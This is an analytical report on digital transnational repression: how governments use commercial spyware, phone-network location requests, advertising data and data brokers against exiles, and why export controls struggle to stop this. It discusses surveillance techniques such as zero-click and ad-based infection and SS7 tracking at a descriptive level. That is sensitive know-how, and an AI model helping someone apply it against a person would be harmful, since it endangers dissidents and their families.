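# AI-enabled transnational repression and the limits of surveillance export controls

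## Transnational repression and export control: the basic terms

Transnational repression is what a government does across its borders to silence exiles, emigrants and their communities. It includes killings and kidnappings, arrests and deportations that the government obtains from another state, cancelled passports, hacked phones, and pressure on relatives who stayed at home. Although the practice is old (a Soviet agent murdered Leon Trotsky in Mexico in 1940), the term came into wide policy use only after 2021, when Freedom House, a Washington non-profit that monitors political rights, published the first global survey of the subject, Schenkkan and Linzer's *Out of Sight, Not Out of Reach* (2021).

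Transnational repression has no official definition. OHCHR's *Transnational Repression* (2025), a brief from the UN human rights office, offers a working definition of acts by which a state, or someone acting for it, tries to deter, silence or punish people who criticise it from outside its territory. Sources differ on who can be a victim. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in Freedom House's latest annual report, *Collaboration and Resistance*, want governments to limit the term to people abroad who share a national connection with the state that pursues them. The European Parliament's resolution *Countering transnational repression* (2026) also includes people who defend or assist exiles but have no tie to that state. When Hong Kong's authorities threaten European politicians with prosecution, the threats therefore count as transnational repression under the Parliament's definition but not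 under Freedom House's. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, treats the matter as unsettled.

Digital transnational repression is transnational repression that a government carries out with digital tools, for example by hacking a person's phone, tracking their location or harassing them online. It is harmful in itself and can also lead to physical violence. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert (2026) told a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee that data on where a person lives and travels can help someone plan an assault or a kidnapping. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that has investigated digital spying for over two decades.

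Deibert also separates transnational repression from foreign interference, in which one government meddles in the affairs of another. A government hunting an exile may not care which country the exile lives in, except as it affects the consequences of getting caught. He thinks the distinction matters in practice because officials who treat these cases as interference tend to hand them to security agencies. Some victims told his researchers that those agencies treated them more as potential sources than as people in need of help. The European Parliament classes transnational repression as foreign interference, but its members also said that treating it mainly as a security matter leaves victims poorly protected, which is close to Deibert's view.

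### Who does it, and how often

Freedom House has the most comprehensive global data. Its researchers log incidents from 2014 onwards, and each edition adds to the last.

| Period | Incidents | Governments responsible | Countries where incidents took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to November 2020 | 608 | 31 | 79 |
| 2014 to 2024 | 1,219 | 48 | 103 |
| 2014 to 2025 | 1,375 | 54 | 107 |

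The middle row comes from Freedom House's *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression*, and the last from the April 2026 report and its press release. The last two totals differ by 156, but Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recorded only 126 new incidents for 2025. The other 30 are presumably older cases that were discovered late.

The table shows running totals, which can only go up, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Schenkkan (2025), in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression*, argues that transnational repression is growing because states face few consequences, more people migrate, and surveillance technology has become cheaper and easier to use. The yearly numbers are not enough to confirm or refute that. The database grew by roughly 150 incidents a year between its first edition and the end of 2024, and by about the same in the latest edition. The number of governments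 active in a single year is a better sign of spread. It was thirty in 2025, according to Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*, almost as many as the researchers had found in the first seven years combined. Some of that increase may be due to better detection.

Ten governments account for over 70% of the incidents. China leads with 319, followed by Turkey (160), Russia (100), Tajikistan (94) and Egypt (62). The other five are Turkmenistan, Cambodia, Iran, Uzbekistan and Belarus. Their targets are mostly political activists, journalists, former insiders and members of ethnic or religious minorities. In the data to 2024, 64% of incidents involved people of Muslim origin, and in over 46% the pursuing state had accused the target of terrorism or extremism.

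Physical transnational repression usually involves the host country's own officials. Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up 97 of the 126 incidents in 2025, and host-country authorities helped in 780 of the 1,219 incidents between 2014 and 2024. In one of the gravest cases of 2025, Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China in February. Controls on surveillance technology could not have prevented this, because Thai officials had held the men in immigration detention for over a decade and no tracking was needed.

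### What the counts leave out

Freedom House's *Transnational Repression* (2022) limits its database to direct, physical incidents. Its coding rules list assassinations and assassination attempts, assaults, unexplained disappearances, detentions of more than 12 hours at the origin government's request, unlawful deportations, and renditions, meaning forcible returns with little or no legal process. Coders grade each source from 0 to 3 and exclude from the published data any incident supported only by social media or similar material. They also grade their confidence that the state was behind the incident, with one point each for a known campaign against the person or group, a clear political motive, and a clear mechanism.

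Coders treat spyware and digital threats differently, recording only whether a government has used each tactic and not the number of cases. Schenkkan and Linzer explained in 2021 that such remote threats are so common that measuring them is practically impossible. Of the 31 governments then in the database, at least 17 also used spyware abroad.

The Khashoggi case, the best known, shows the effect. In 2018 the Citizen Lab found that Saudi operators had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group, to hack the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident living in Canada. For months they could follow his conversations with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents then murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The coding rules count the murder as an incident but record the hacking only as part of a single mark for Saudi Arabia as a country.

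Many cases also go unreported because, the European Parliament noted, victims fear for relatives, distrust the police or do not speak the language. Victims who did report digital attacks told Deibert's team that officers often could not work out who was responsible. Freedom House reckons that even its count of physical cases captures only a small fraction of them. For example, its researchers do not normally count immigration detention in the United States unless it ends in deportation or a foreign government asked for it.

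US intelligence agencies reported in 2024 that at least 74 countries had contracted with private firms for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. This figure is often cited in discussions of transnational repression, but it does not show how many of those governments used spyware against people abroad. A government may buy it for use at home, against criminals or domestic opponents.

### Five steps from a phone to a threat

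A government can pursue a critic abroad with digital tools in five steps. It can skip some or start partway through, for example with a photograph from a demonstration.

1. *Get into a device.* Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell to governments and that secretly reads and controls a phone or computer. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones. It does not help once someone is reading the phone itself.
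2. *Locate a person.* Phone networks exchange messages, known as signalling, to route calls and texts, and these also reveal where a phone is. Advertising intelligence gets at the same thing through the location and device data that apps pass to advertisers. Data brokers, firms that collect personal data from many sources and sell it, can supply addresses and much else.
3. *Identify a person.* Face search software compares a picture with a large store of pictures and returns likely matches. Deanonymisation is the work of finding the real person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account.
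4. *Analyse the material.* Somebody has to turn stolen messages, locations and names into a usable file on the target's home, workplace, usual routes and friends. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that can read, write, translate and program, can take over part of that reading.
5. *Apply pressure.* The government, or people working for it, threatens the target or the target's family, spreads smears, seeks an arrest, or sends someone to the door.

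Deibert's investigators have seen governments combine these methods, and he stresses that the tools are all commercially available. The evidence for AI's role is more uneven. He reports that the Citizen Lab has already found AI tools used in phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or access, and in covert influence campaigns. He also reasonably predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and precision of transnational repression. In 2024, US intelligence agencies judged that governments were likely to use generative AI for this purpose, which was also a forecast, but their 2025 and 2026 assessments do not discuss transnational repression. The European Parliament made the strongest claim, that AI had "exponentially increased" the reach of the practice, but gave no figure to support it.

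### One sale, from application to delivery

Drawing on the political scientist Yossi Shain, Schenkkan and Linzer explain that whether a government goes after exiles depends on how threatening they seem, its capacity to reach them, and the drawbacks of doing so. Export control affects that capacity. It is the set of rules a state uses to decide which goods, software and technology may leave its territory, and for whom.

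Suppose a company in an EU country makes spyware, and the interior ministry of a non-EU state wants to buy it. The company must first check whether the spyware is a dual-use item, meaning a good, software or technology with both civilian and military or security uses. It consults the EU's control list, which sets out the items that need a licence before export. Much of this list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states on which arms and dual-use items to control. The EU list includes systems for running spyware, so the company needs a licence, which is official permission for this particular export.

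The company applies to its own country's licensing authority, describing the product, naming the ministry as the end user and stating the end use. The ministry will normally sign a declaration that it will use the system only for the stated purpose and will not pass it on. That purpose is likely to be fighting crime or terrorism, but the Freedom House figures show that states pursuing exiles often accuse them of terrorism. The form can therefore be truthful even if the ministry intends to use the system for repression.

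Officials then weigh the application. They may ask their foreign ministry and intelligence services about the buyer's record, and they may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. If they grant it, the company sends the software, and its engineers install the system and train the buyer's staff.

Months later, an officer at the ministry enters the phone number of a journalist who fled to a country that is neither the seller's nor the buyer's. Nothing leaves the EU when this happens, and nobody applies for a licence. The police where she lives may never learn that a licence exists. The licensing authority keeps some control because spyware needs constant updating, but it must find out about the targeting before it can respond by suspending the licence or refusing the next application.

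If the ministry instead wants face search software, which the control list does not name, the sale may still need a licence under a catch-all control, a rule that covers unlisted items because of their likely use or user. EU law has one for cyber-surveillance items, its term for products specially designed to monitor people covertly by extracting, collecting or analysing data from information systems. Officials can notify the company that it needs a licence because of what the buyer may do. If the company's own checks point to abuse, it must tell the officials, who decide whether to require a licence. How well a catch-all control works therefore depends on what officials and the company know about the buyer, and the company risks losing the sale if it looks into the buyer.

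An export control applies to a product and its destination, whereas a sanction applies to a person or organisation. A government may freeze their assets, forbid its own citizens to do business with them or refuse them a visa. In 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on members of the Intellexa consortium, a group of spyware firms. The US Commerce Department's Entity List is an export control, though it is easy to confuse with sanctions because it names foreign organisations. Exports to those organisations need a licence, which the department usually refuses. Commerce added NSO Group to the list in November 2021, which restricts what American suppliers may send to NSO. Israel's licensing officials decide whether NSO may sell Pegasus to another government.

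Many proposals to curb digital transnational repression focus on export licensing. OHCHR has recommended a moratorium on spyware exports. In November 2025, in *MEPs warn of increasing repression of human rights activists across borders*, members of the European Parliament asked for a ban on exports of spyware and dual-use goods to authoritarian regimes found guilty of transnational repression, and the Parliament's 2026 resolution called for stringent export controls. Deibert faults Canada for having no export controls on spyware firms. These proposals all regulate cross-border sales, but the harm comes from use, which may start long after delivery and affect someone in a country that had no part in the sale. The question is how much of that harm sales rules can prevent at each of the five steps, including those where a government can get what it needs without importing a product.

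## Commercial spyware on exiles' phones

To read an exile's messages, a government first has to get into the exile's phone, and it usually needs a supplier to do that. Many larger states can make some surveillance tools themselves, but even well-funded ones buy part of what they use (Bromley and Maletta, *Export Controls and Spyware*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025). Because getting into the phone tends to begin with a purchase, export controls should have the best chance of working at this step.

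### From an order to an infected phone

NSO Group licenses Pegasus by the number of phones a customer can monitor at once, according to the Citizen Lab's *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018), and its licences also seem to limit the countries where a customer may infect phones. Researchers use the term "operator" for the team that runs the system for one customer.

The older method of installing spyware requires the victim to open a link or a file. In the summer of 2018, Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, received a text message that looked like a DHL delivery notice. He had bought something on Amazon that morning and assumed the message was about his order. The link led to a web address that the Citizen Lab had already tied to Pegasus.

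Newer attacks, known as zero-click, need no action from the victim. The operator sends data that a phone processes automatically, for example through a messaging service, and a flaw in the phone's software lets the spyware in. Phones with up-to-date software can still be infected. In early 2025, Paragon's Graphite spyware infected journalists' iPhones that were running Apple's latest software, according to SecurityWeek. Apple fixed the flaw in February.

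Spyware can also infect phones through advertisements. CyberInsider reported on leaked documents from Intellexa, the group of firms behind the spyware Predator, that describe a system for infecting a phone simply by displaying an advertisement on it. The documents alone did not prove that anyone had used the system. In October 2026, the Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) gave the first public confirmation that a zero-click attack through targeted advertisements had worked. The attack infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera with spyware from a different vendor, Candiru.

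Once the spyware is on a phone, its operator can copy contacts, photographs, emails and chats, and listen to live calls made through messaging apps. The operator can also switch on the microphone and camera and pick up conversations in the room, including those of people who never used the phone.

Spyware vendors stay involved after the sale. Hacking Team, a firm in Milan, sold governments spyware called Remote Control System. The Citizen Lab's *Hacking Team Reloaded* (2015) traces data from an infected computer through a chain of servers in third countries to a machine that appeared to belong to the customer. Each update needed a licence file from the company, which said its product "soon becomes useless" without support. Some vendors may be closer still to their customers' operations. According to the security blog Breached.company, journalists and Amnesty International found from leaked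 files that Intellexa had kept secret remote access to systems it had installed in government facilities.

Vendors can also build geographical limits into their spyware. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus vs. Predator* (2021) describes code in Predator that shuts the program down on phones with an Israeli number or country setting, although the researchers could not tell whether the code ever ran. *Hacking Meduza*, an investigation by the digital rights group Access Now, mentions claims that NSO does not let Estonia target Russian phone numbers. If a vendor can block the targeting of one country's phones, it could do the same for other countries, and a licensing authority could make that a condition of export.

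### How researchers find an infection and look for the customer

Many investigations start with a warning from Apple, which notifies users when it believes state-backed attackers have targeted them. Apple sends these notices in batches, often months after the attack. Galina Timchenko, who heads the independent Russian news outlet Meduza from Latvia, received hers on 22 June 2023, more than four months after Pegasus infected her phone.

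Technicians search the phone for crash reports, records of data leaving the phone at odd moments, and the names of programs that only the spyware runs. Some Pegasus attacks also leave the email address of the Apple account that the operator used. With enough of these traces, researchers can say with high confidence which product was on the phone and roughly when. Finding no traces proves much less, because phones keep logs for a limited time and Predator deletes some of them. The Citizen Lab therefore separates confirmed infections from confirmed attempts, and a phone with only a confirmed attempt may still have been infected.

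It is much harder to work out which government was the customer, because NSO designed Pegasus to hide this. Researchers first group attacks that share servers or accounts, which can be fairly reliable, and treat each group as one operator. They then try to identify the operator from clues such as where its servers are, what its bait messages are about, whose critics it pursues and which countries its licence seems to cover. In 2018 the Citizen Lab found 1,091 Pegasus servers and sorted them into 36 operators. It then checked which internet providers' networks had recently contacted those servers, and found suspected infections on the networks of 120 providers in 45 countries. Ten of the operators appeared to be monitoring phones in more than one country, but it is unclear how many of them were targeting exiles, since police may also pursue criminals across borders.

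### Cases that point to one government

Ethiopia is the earliest well-documented case. Exiled journalists run Ethiopian Satellite Television (ESAT) from the United States and Europe. The Citizen Lab's *Hacking Team and the Targeting of Ethiopian Journalists* (2014) reports that on 20 December 2013 an attacker tried three times in two hours to infect the computers of two ESAT employees, one in Belgium and one in Virginia. The files came over Skype from the account of a former collaborator who had dropped out of touch. When one employee noticed that a supposed article was a program and complained, the attacker sent a Word document instead.

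The files contained what appeared to be RCS. Hacking Team said at the time that it did not sell to "repressive" regimes and that a board with outside members could veto any sale. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page in February 2014, and the attacker's servers went quiet for about six weeks, then apparently received an update. The same attacker targeted ESAT again that November and December, without success, using emails such as one that begged the reader to save the sender's father from execution. Between those attempts, a researcher released a free tool that detected the November version of RCS but not the December one, so Hacking Team had probably updated its product for this customer ten months after the press reported the abuse.

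The link to Ethiopia rests on an address belonging to the state telephone company and on a computer that appeared online as "INSA-PC", which matches the acronym of Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency. The Citizen Lab concluded that the attacker was linked to Ethiopia, but said only that it "may be" the agency. That caution seems right, because anyone could have given a computer that name.

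Ethiopia used spyware from more than one supplier. Citizen Lab had earlier found a copy of FinFisher, another spyware product sold to governments, that used a picture of members of the Ethiopian opposition group Ginbot 7 as bait and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. In 2017 Citizen Lab documented an Ethiopian spying campaign that used products from another company, Cyberbit.

Citizen Lab researchers detected the infection on Abdulaziz's phone before they knew whose phone it was. Their 2018 scan had picked up an infected phone in Quebec that moved between a home internet provider and a university network on summer evenings. The spyware's operator, which they called KINGDOM, had also targeted a Saudi dissident in London and an Amnesty International employee, so they asked around among Saudis in Quebec. Abdulaziz's movements matched on the two evenings they could check, and his phone still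 held the fake DHL message. They had no forensic proof from the phone itself, but any other victim would have had to share his evening routine and both internet providers, and be of similar interest to Saudi Arabia. They concluded with high confidence that the victim was Abdulaziz, and linked the operator to the Saudi government and security services. KINGDOM appeared to be monitoring phones in eleven countries outside Saudi Arabia. NSO had disputed Citizen Lab's findings before, according to CFJC Today's *Controversial spyware used to track Canadian-based activist*.

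Deibert told the Canadian subcommittee that in January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay over £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a dissident living in the city, after finding evidence that Pegasus had infected his phones.

Ayman Nour, an Egyptian opposition politician who ran for president in 2005 and has lived in Turkey since 2015, became suspicious because his iPhone was running hot. The Citizen Lab found two kinds of spyware on it. Pegasus had infected the phone repeatedly since March 2021, including on 22 June. About an hour after the 22 June infection, a link in a WhatsApp message opened on the phone and installed Predator. The messages came from someone calling herself Dr Rania Shhab, and some included what looked like Egyptian news headlines. An exiled Egyptian television presenter, who remained anonymous, received a similar link.

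The researchers attributed the Predator attacks to the Egyptian government with "medium-high confidence". The messages came from Egyptian phone numbers, the fake websites imitated Egyptian ones, and an internet scan had identified Egypt as a likely Predator customer. A different government client, which the researchers did not name, operated the Pegasus spyware on the same phone. Intellexa's website at the time described the group as "EU-based and regulated".

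### Cases with no named customer

Between August 2020 and June 2023, operators of Pegasus spyware attacked the phones of at least eight Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in the EU. *Hacking Meduza* and Access Now's *Exiled, then spied on* document the dates and circumstances of these attacks.

| Person | Based in | Date | Finding | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
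| Maria Epifanova, Russian newspaper editor | Riga | August 2020 | Infection | Had just received accreditation for a press conference by the exiled Belarusian opposition leader |
| Belarusian activist (anonymous) | Vilnius | March 2021 | Infection | Anniversary of Belarus's 1918 declaration of independence |
| Andrei Sannikov, Belarusian politician | Warsaw | September 2021 | Infection | Former presidential candidate and political prisoner |
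| Evgeny Erlikh, Israeli-Russian journalist | Riga | November 2022 | Infection | On holiday in Austria |
| Evgeny Pavlov, Latvian journalist | Riga | November 2022, April 2023 | Attempts | First attempt on about the same day as the attack on Erlikh |
| Natallia Radzina, Belarusian editor | Warsaw | December 2022 (twice), January 2023 | Infections | First infection the day after an anti-war conference in Vilnius |
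| Galina Timchenko, Russian publisher | Latvia | February 2023 | Infection | In Berlin for a private meeting of exiled Russian media |
| Russian journalist (anonymous) | Vilnius | June 2023 | Attempt | Day before an event for exiled journalists in Riga |

Several of the dates fall close to a public event or a meeting of exiles, but that does not identify the operator, because many governments might want to know what exiled Russians discuss among themselves.

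The Apple accounts left on the phones are better evidence. One account turned up on the phones of Radzina, Pavlov and one of the anonymous exiles. A second was used against both Pavlov and Erlikh, and a third against both Radzina and Sannikov. If each account belongs to a single operator, as the researchers believe, one operator attacked Radzina, Pavlov and the anonymous exile. The link to Erlikh and Sannikov is less certain, because two customers can attack the same phone, as happened to Nour. The Citizen Lab's *By Whose Authority* (2024) therefore says that the pattern suggests a single customer in five of the cases but does not prove it.

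Access Now relied on NSO's claim that it sells only to state agencies and considered which of them might be responsible. Russia and Belarus had the clearest motive, but the Citizen Lab has no evidence that either was a Pegasus customer. Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, which have ties to Russia, are suspected users but had shown no sign of targeting people in the EU. Latvia appears to have Pegasus but not to use it abroad. Poland reportedly stopped using it in 2021, and Germany's reported customer is a police agency. That left the Dutch intelligence service and an unnamed Estonian agency, which both appear to use Pegasus extensively in other European countries, though Access Now did not accuse either of them.

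If an EU government was responsible, the hacking was not transnational repression in the sense used here, because the government would have been spying on foreigners for its own security, not silencing its own exiles. The victims' loss of privacy is the same. The possibility is still awkward for export control, because licensing officials would be inclined to approve sales to an agency of an EU member state.

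A case that came to light in 2026 strengthens the suspicion of a European customer. *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) examines the iPhone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and former member of the European Parliament. Pegasus infected it in October 2022 and again in March 2023, while he sat on the parliamentary committee investigating Pegasus. On the day of the first infection he was in hospital, where he was visited by a committee witness, a Greek reporter who had himself been a target of Predator. The phone could have picked up their discussion as well as medical conversations. Kouloglou is not an exile, but the Apple account used in the first attack was also one of those used against the Russian and Belarusian exiles.

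The researchers found nothing to implicate Greece, which has no known link to NSO. They reason that the customer's licence must have covered several EU countries, because the infections took place in Greece and Belgium. This reasoning depends on the same customer having carried out both, which they could not establish. The exiles' phones provide independent support for the inference, because a single account had attacked people based in Latvia, Lithuania and Poland.

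The evidence in this case was more than three years old when the technicians saw it, and Kouloglou did not remember receiving Apple's three warnings. Such delays are one reason few documented cross-border cases date from the last two years. Governments still use Pegasus. In September 2026, the Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed an infection on the phone of a member of Serbia's protest movement, though that case was domestic.

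### The vendors' defence

Spyware firms have defended themselves in much the same way for over a decade. In 2018 the Citizen Lab compared statements by FinFisher, Hacking Team, Cyberbit and NSO and found three common claims: the products are for catching terrorists and criminals, the company vets its customers, and it investigates allegations of abuse and acts on them.

The claim about crime has some merit. Encryption does hinder legitimate investigations, and the public record is bound to be skewed toward abuse. Researchers mostly examine the phones of journalists and activists who ask them for help, and criminals who suspect that police are monitoring their phones are unlikely to do the same. The documented cases therefore cannot show what share of spyware use is abusive.

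But the defence, like the declaration a buyer signs for an export licence, depends on whom the customer calls a terrorist. In 2012 an Ethiopian court convicted the journalist Eskinder Nega of terrorism and sentenced him to 18 years in prison after he published a column criticising the detention of journalists. Hacking Team offered its product as a way to monitor people outside the customer's borders, so customers who used it on someone abroad were not misusing it. The country where the target lived had not necessarily agreed, however, and the Citizen Lab knew of no legal authority for the hacking of Abdulaziz in Canada.

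Vendors sometimes act on abuse. In June 2021 NSO disclosed that it had cut off a client, apparently after revelations about spying on Al Jazeera journalists. The *New York Times* later identified the client as Saudi Arabia. About a month after NSO's disclosure, the Citizen Lab's scans found a new server in Saudi Arabia that looked like a Predator customer's. The researchers call this only a possible sign that the Saudis had switched suppliers. If they had, NSO's refusal delayed them only briefly. One country's refusal to license an export would likewise cause little delay if another country's vendors were willing to sell.

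### Price, staff and the number of targets

Commercial spyware is powerful but poorly suited to watching a whole diaspora. Pegasus is expensive, and customers that can monitor only a limited number of phones at once have to choose their targets. The Citizen Lab used this as evidence in the Abdulaziz case, reasoning that an operator would not use a licence on someone of no interest to Saudi Arabia. Meduza (2023) wrote of states that might have spent millions of dollars to get into Timchenko's phone.

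The other limit is the staff that spyware operations need. Whoever tried to infect ESAT wrote emails for particular readers, took part in Skype chats and argued with a suspicious employee. Once an attack succeeds, someone who knows the language has to read and listen to the results. Infections can also be short and need repeating, as Radzina's three in under seven weeks suggest, and an Apple software update can disable a method overnight.

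These limits can change. An operator who attacks through advertisements does not have to write a convincing message. Hacking Team claimed in a sales pitch that RCS could handle "hundreds of thousands of targets", but nothing in the documented cases comes near that number.

Counting infected phones also understates how many people a government can reach. Operators tend to choose editors, organisers and politicians, whose phones hold other people's secrets. The greatest fear of ESAT's journalists was that spies had obtained contact lists that would lead the government to their sources inside Ethiopia. Saudi intelligence could read Khashoggi's messages to Abdulaziz on Abdulaziz's phone, without infecting Khashoggi's.

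## Tracking location through phone networks, advertising data and commercial databases

Spyware reveals a phone's location along with everything else on it, but it is an expensive way to locate someone. Phone companies, advertising firms and database companies already hold location data for ordinary commercial reasons, and outsiders can buy it or trick the companies into giving it up. These methods don't require breaking into the exile's phone, so a technician who examines it later will usually find nothing. There is therefore less public evidence than there is for spyware, and most of it shows only that a state had one of these tools or could have used it. It rarely shows that someone tracked an exile.

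### Location requests between phone networks

A phone company must know where a travelling customer is to put a call through. When a customer from Riyadh lands in New York, the Saudi and American networks exchange signalling messages about the phone, including requests for its location. Operators normally use these requests to help calculate roaming charges, according to The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia implicated in phone spying campaign against citizens in US* (2020).

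Phone networks seldom verify who sent a request for a phone's location. The Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* explained in April 2026 that the signalling system connects more than a thousand operators and was designed on the assumption that they could all trust one another. SS7, the older signalling protocol, cannot confirm who sent a message. Diameter, the newer protocol that 4G and most 5G networks use for roaming, can verify senders and encrypt traffic, but operators have largely failed to turn those protections on. Many operators have slowly installed firewalls against suspicious requests, but attackers can get past some of them by switching between the two protocols. Phone owners can do little about this, because the flaw is in the networks and a phone update cannot fix it.

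Firms that deliver bulk texts or look up numbers for businesses also connect to the system and can send these messages. Some operators also lease out their network addresses, and a surveillance firm that rents one sends its requests under the operator's name. The Citizen Lab cites reports that the Israeli company Rayzone leased access from operators in Jersey, Guernsey and elsewhere, and that the Swiss company Fink Telecom Services also leased addresses. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, banned such leasing in April 2025 and gave most existing leases a year to end. The ban closes only one source, since the attacks that the Citizen Lab analysed used identifiers from networks in more than fifteen countries and territories, including Israel, Sweden, Cambodia and Rwanda.

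Those attacks belonged to two campaigns. In one, in November 2024, somebody repeatedly tried to locate a company executive. The other used text messages with hidden commands for the SIM card and, according to CyberInsider, involved over 15,000 location-tracking attempts since 2022. The researchers suspect that a commercial vendor was working for state intelligence agencies, but they did not name a customer. An operator's address on a message does not prove that the operator sent it, because the sender may have rented or faked the address.

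Ownership of a network is a better clue to who is behind the tracking, but it is still ambiguous. Researchers traced a seven-month campaign of tracking African phone customers' locations to GTel Mobile, an operator owned by Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security. They concluded that either the ministry knew of or allowed the tracking, or someone did it despite the state's ownership (The Intercept, 2023). Nothing suggests that the targets were Vietnamese exiles.

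### The Saudi requests

In the best-known case, a whistleblower gave the *Guardian* records in March 2020 of requests for the location of Saudi phones in the United States. The requests appeared to come from the three largest Saudi operators, which together had sent one American operator an average of 2.3 million a month since November 2019. PhoneArena's *FCC inaction allows Saudis to use U.S. cell networks to spy* reported that phones were located as often as two to 13 times an hour and that the data could have placed them to within hundreds of metres.

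Billing alone does not easily explain the pattern, because an unusually high number of these requests is a known sign of tracking. The records do not show how many people were affected. If every phone had been located at those rates day and night, the 2.3 million requests would cover about 250 to 1,600 phones, or more if the tracking had been less constant.

The records also contained no names. Privacy International's *Call Data Records* (2020) repeats the *Guardian*'s wording that Saudi Arabia "appears to be" exploiting the phone network to follow its citizens. All the requests concerned phones registered in Saudi Arabia, so they would have covered students, tourists and business travellers, but not a dissident who had settled in America and bought a local number. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can track its citizens abroad in bulk, but weaker evidence that Saudi Arabia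 targeted particular critics this way.

### First Wap

The First Wap archive comes closer to showing the tracking of individual exiles. First Wap is a Jakarta company whose founder, the former Siemens engineer Josef Fuchs, saw in the early 2000s that SS7 could be used to find phones. Its product, Altamides, can locate a phone from its number alone. A reporter at Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, found an archive of Altamides tracking records on the deep web, and more than 70 journalists helped investigate it. The newsroom's *Surveillance Secrets* (October 2025) describes 1.5 million records covering more than 14,000 phone numbers and people tracked in over 160 countries.

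The records listed phone numbers without names, so the reporters spent months identifying the owners and grouped numbers that were linked by time or place. One group consisted of associates of Patrick Karegeya, a Rwandan opposition leader who had fled to South Africa. Somebody tracked them before Karegeya was assassinated in a Johannesburg hotel room. The archive also contains the number of Benny Wenda, who campaigns from Britain for West Papua's independence from Indonesia.

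The Karegeya records are the strongest published sign that signalling data played a part in the pursuit of an exile, but they do not prove it. Lighthouse Reports did not name the client, and nothing it published shows that the killers used the locations. A government is the natural suspect in both cases, but the archive also includes people tracked by private users. One man used Altamides for ten months to stalk a woman, including while she was on holiday in Goa, and a British corporate investigations firm used it to look into its clients' opponents.

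First Wap denies any illegal activity or human rights violations. It says that it does no tracking itself, does not know how customers use the product after installation, and checks every government client against sanctions lists. Lighthouse Reports tested these claims in June 2025 by sending undercover reporters to a surveillance trade fair in Prague, where they asked, among other things, whether the company could help a government monitor opponents abroad. The sales director, Günther Rudolph, raised one concern, that some of the buyers might be under sanctions and European staff could go to prison for arranging the sale. He said such deals went through Jakarta, and the next day the two sides discussed using a shell company. First Wap later blamed "misunderstandings" and said its executives had been speaking only of what was technically feasible. The company's base matters partly because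 Indonesia has looser rules on exporting surveillance technology, as Amnesty International's *Europe* (2025) points out.

### How advertising data become a movement history

Phone-network signalling gives the current location of a phone to someone who has its number, whereas a person with advertising data can pick a place, find the phones that were there, and trace their movements back over months or years.

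The data come from advertising auctions and from tracking software built into apps. Whenever an app or website shows an advertisement, an automated auction decides which one, and in under a second it passes details about the user to dozens or hundreds of firms that might bid. Any of these firms can keep what it receives. The Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) reports that auctions broadcast an average European's data a few hundred times a day. App makers add the tracking software themselves, sometimes in exchange for money. A typical record from either source contains the time, an advertising identifier (a code that marks one particular phone) and often a location.

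Records with the same identifier together form a history of where the phone has been. Its usual location at night is probably the owner's home, and its usual location during working hours is probably their workplace. Very few people share both with anyone else. The names of Wi-Fi networks may reveal a surname or an employer. Other firms sell lists that link identifiers directly to names, email addresses and phone numbers, which is why the US Federal Trade Commission has said the identifiers "offer no anonymity in the marketplace".

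Tracking a person's location can take little data. In 2025 a US data broker gave the Belgian journalist Nicolas Baudoux a free two-week data sample, which was enough to show where a colleague at the newspaper *L'Echo* had been, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026).

### Webloc and its customers

Webloc is the best-documented product of this kind. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced it in 2020, and the American firm Penlink has sold it since the two merged in 2023. The Citizen Lab studied Webloc using sales documents, contracts and a leaked proposal to the police of El Salvador. The proposal described records from 500 million devices worldwide, updated every four to 24 hours, and a later US contract document mentions three years of history. One screenshot shows a person's movements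 from Germany through Austria to Hungary. Another shows a map of Singapore from which, according to the proposal, an analyst could safely deduce where a phone's owner lived and worked.

Police in Tucson, Arizona, have described searching for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries, and finding that one returned to the same apartment after each crime. That led them to a suspect, his workplace and a former girlfriend. The same steps would work starting from a protest outside an embassy or the office of an exile newspaper, although nobody has published a case of a government doing this to an exile.

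Advertising data covers only phones with apps that pass on their location, and Apple in particular has made it harder for apps to do so. The advertising industry admits that much of its location data is wrong, and updates that arrive hours late are of little use for following someone in real time. None of this protects a person whose phone does appear in the data, because someone tracking a single phone can ignore errors in the data on others.

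Webloc is also cheaper and less selective than spyware. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, paid around $90,000 for it and a companion product in 2022 and 2023. El Salvador's police paid $680,000 for a package of three Cobwebs products. Customers do not need a licence for each target, because the system collects data on everyone and they choose whom to look at afterwards.

Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, and the country bought six more licences in March 2026. Austria's interior ministry has since turned out to be a customer. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, November 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation that found customers in eight more countries, including Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia stands out because Saudi operators have already hacked exiles'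 phones with Pegasus.

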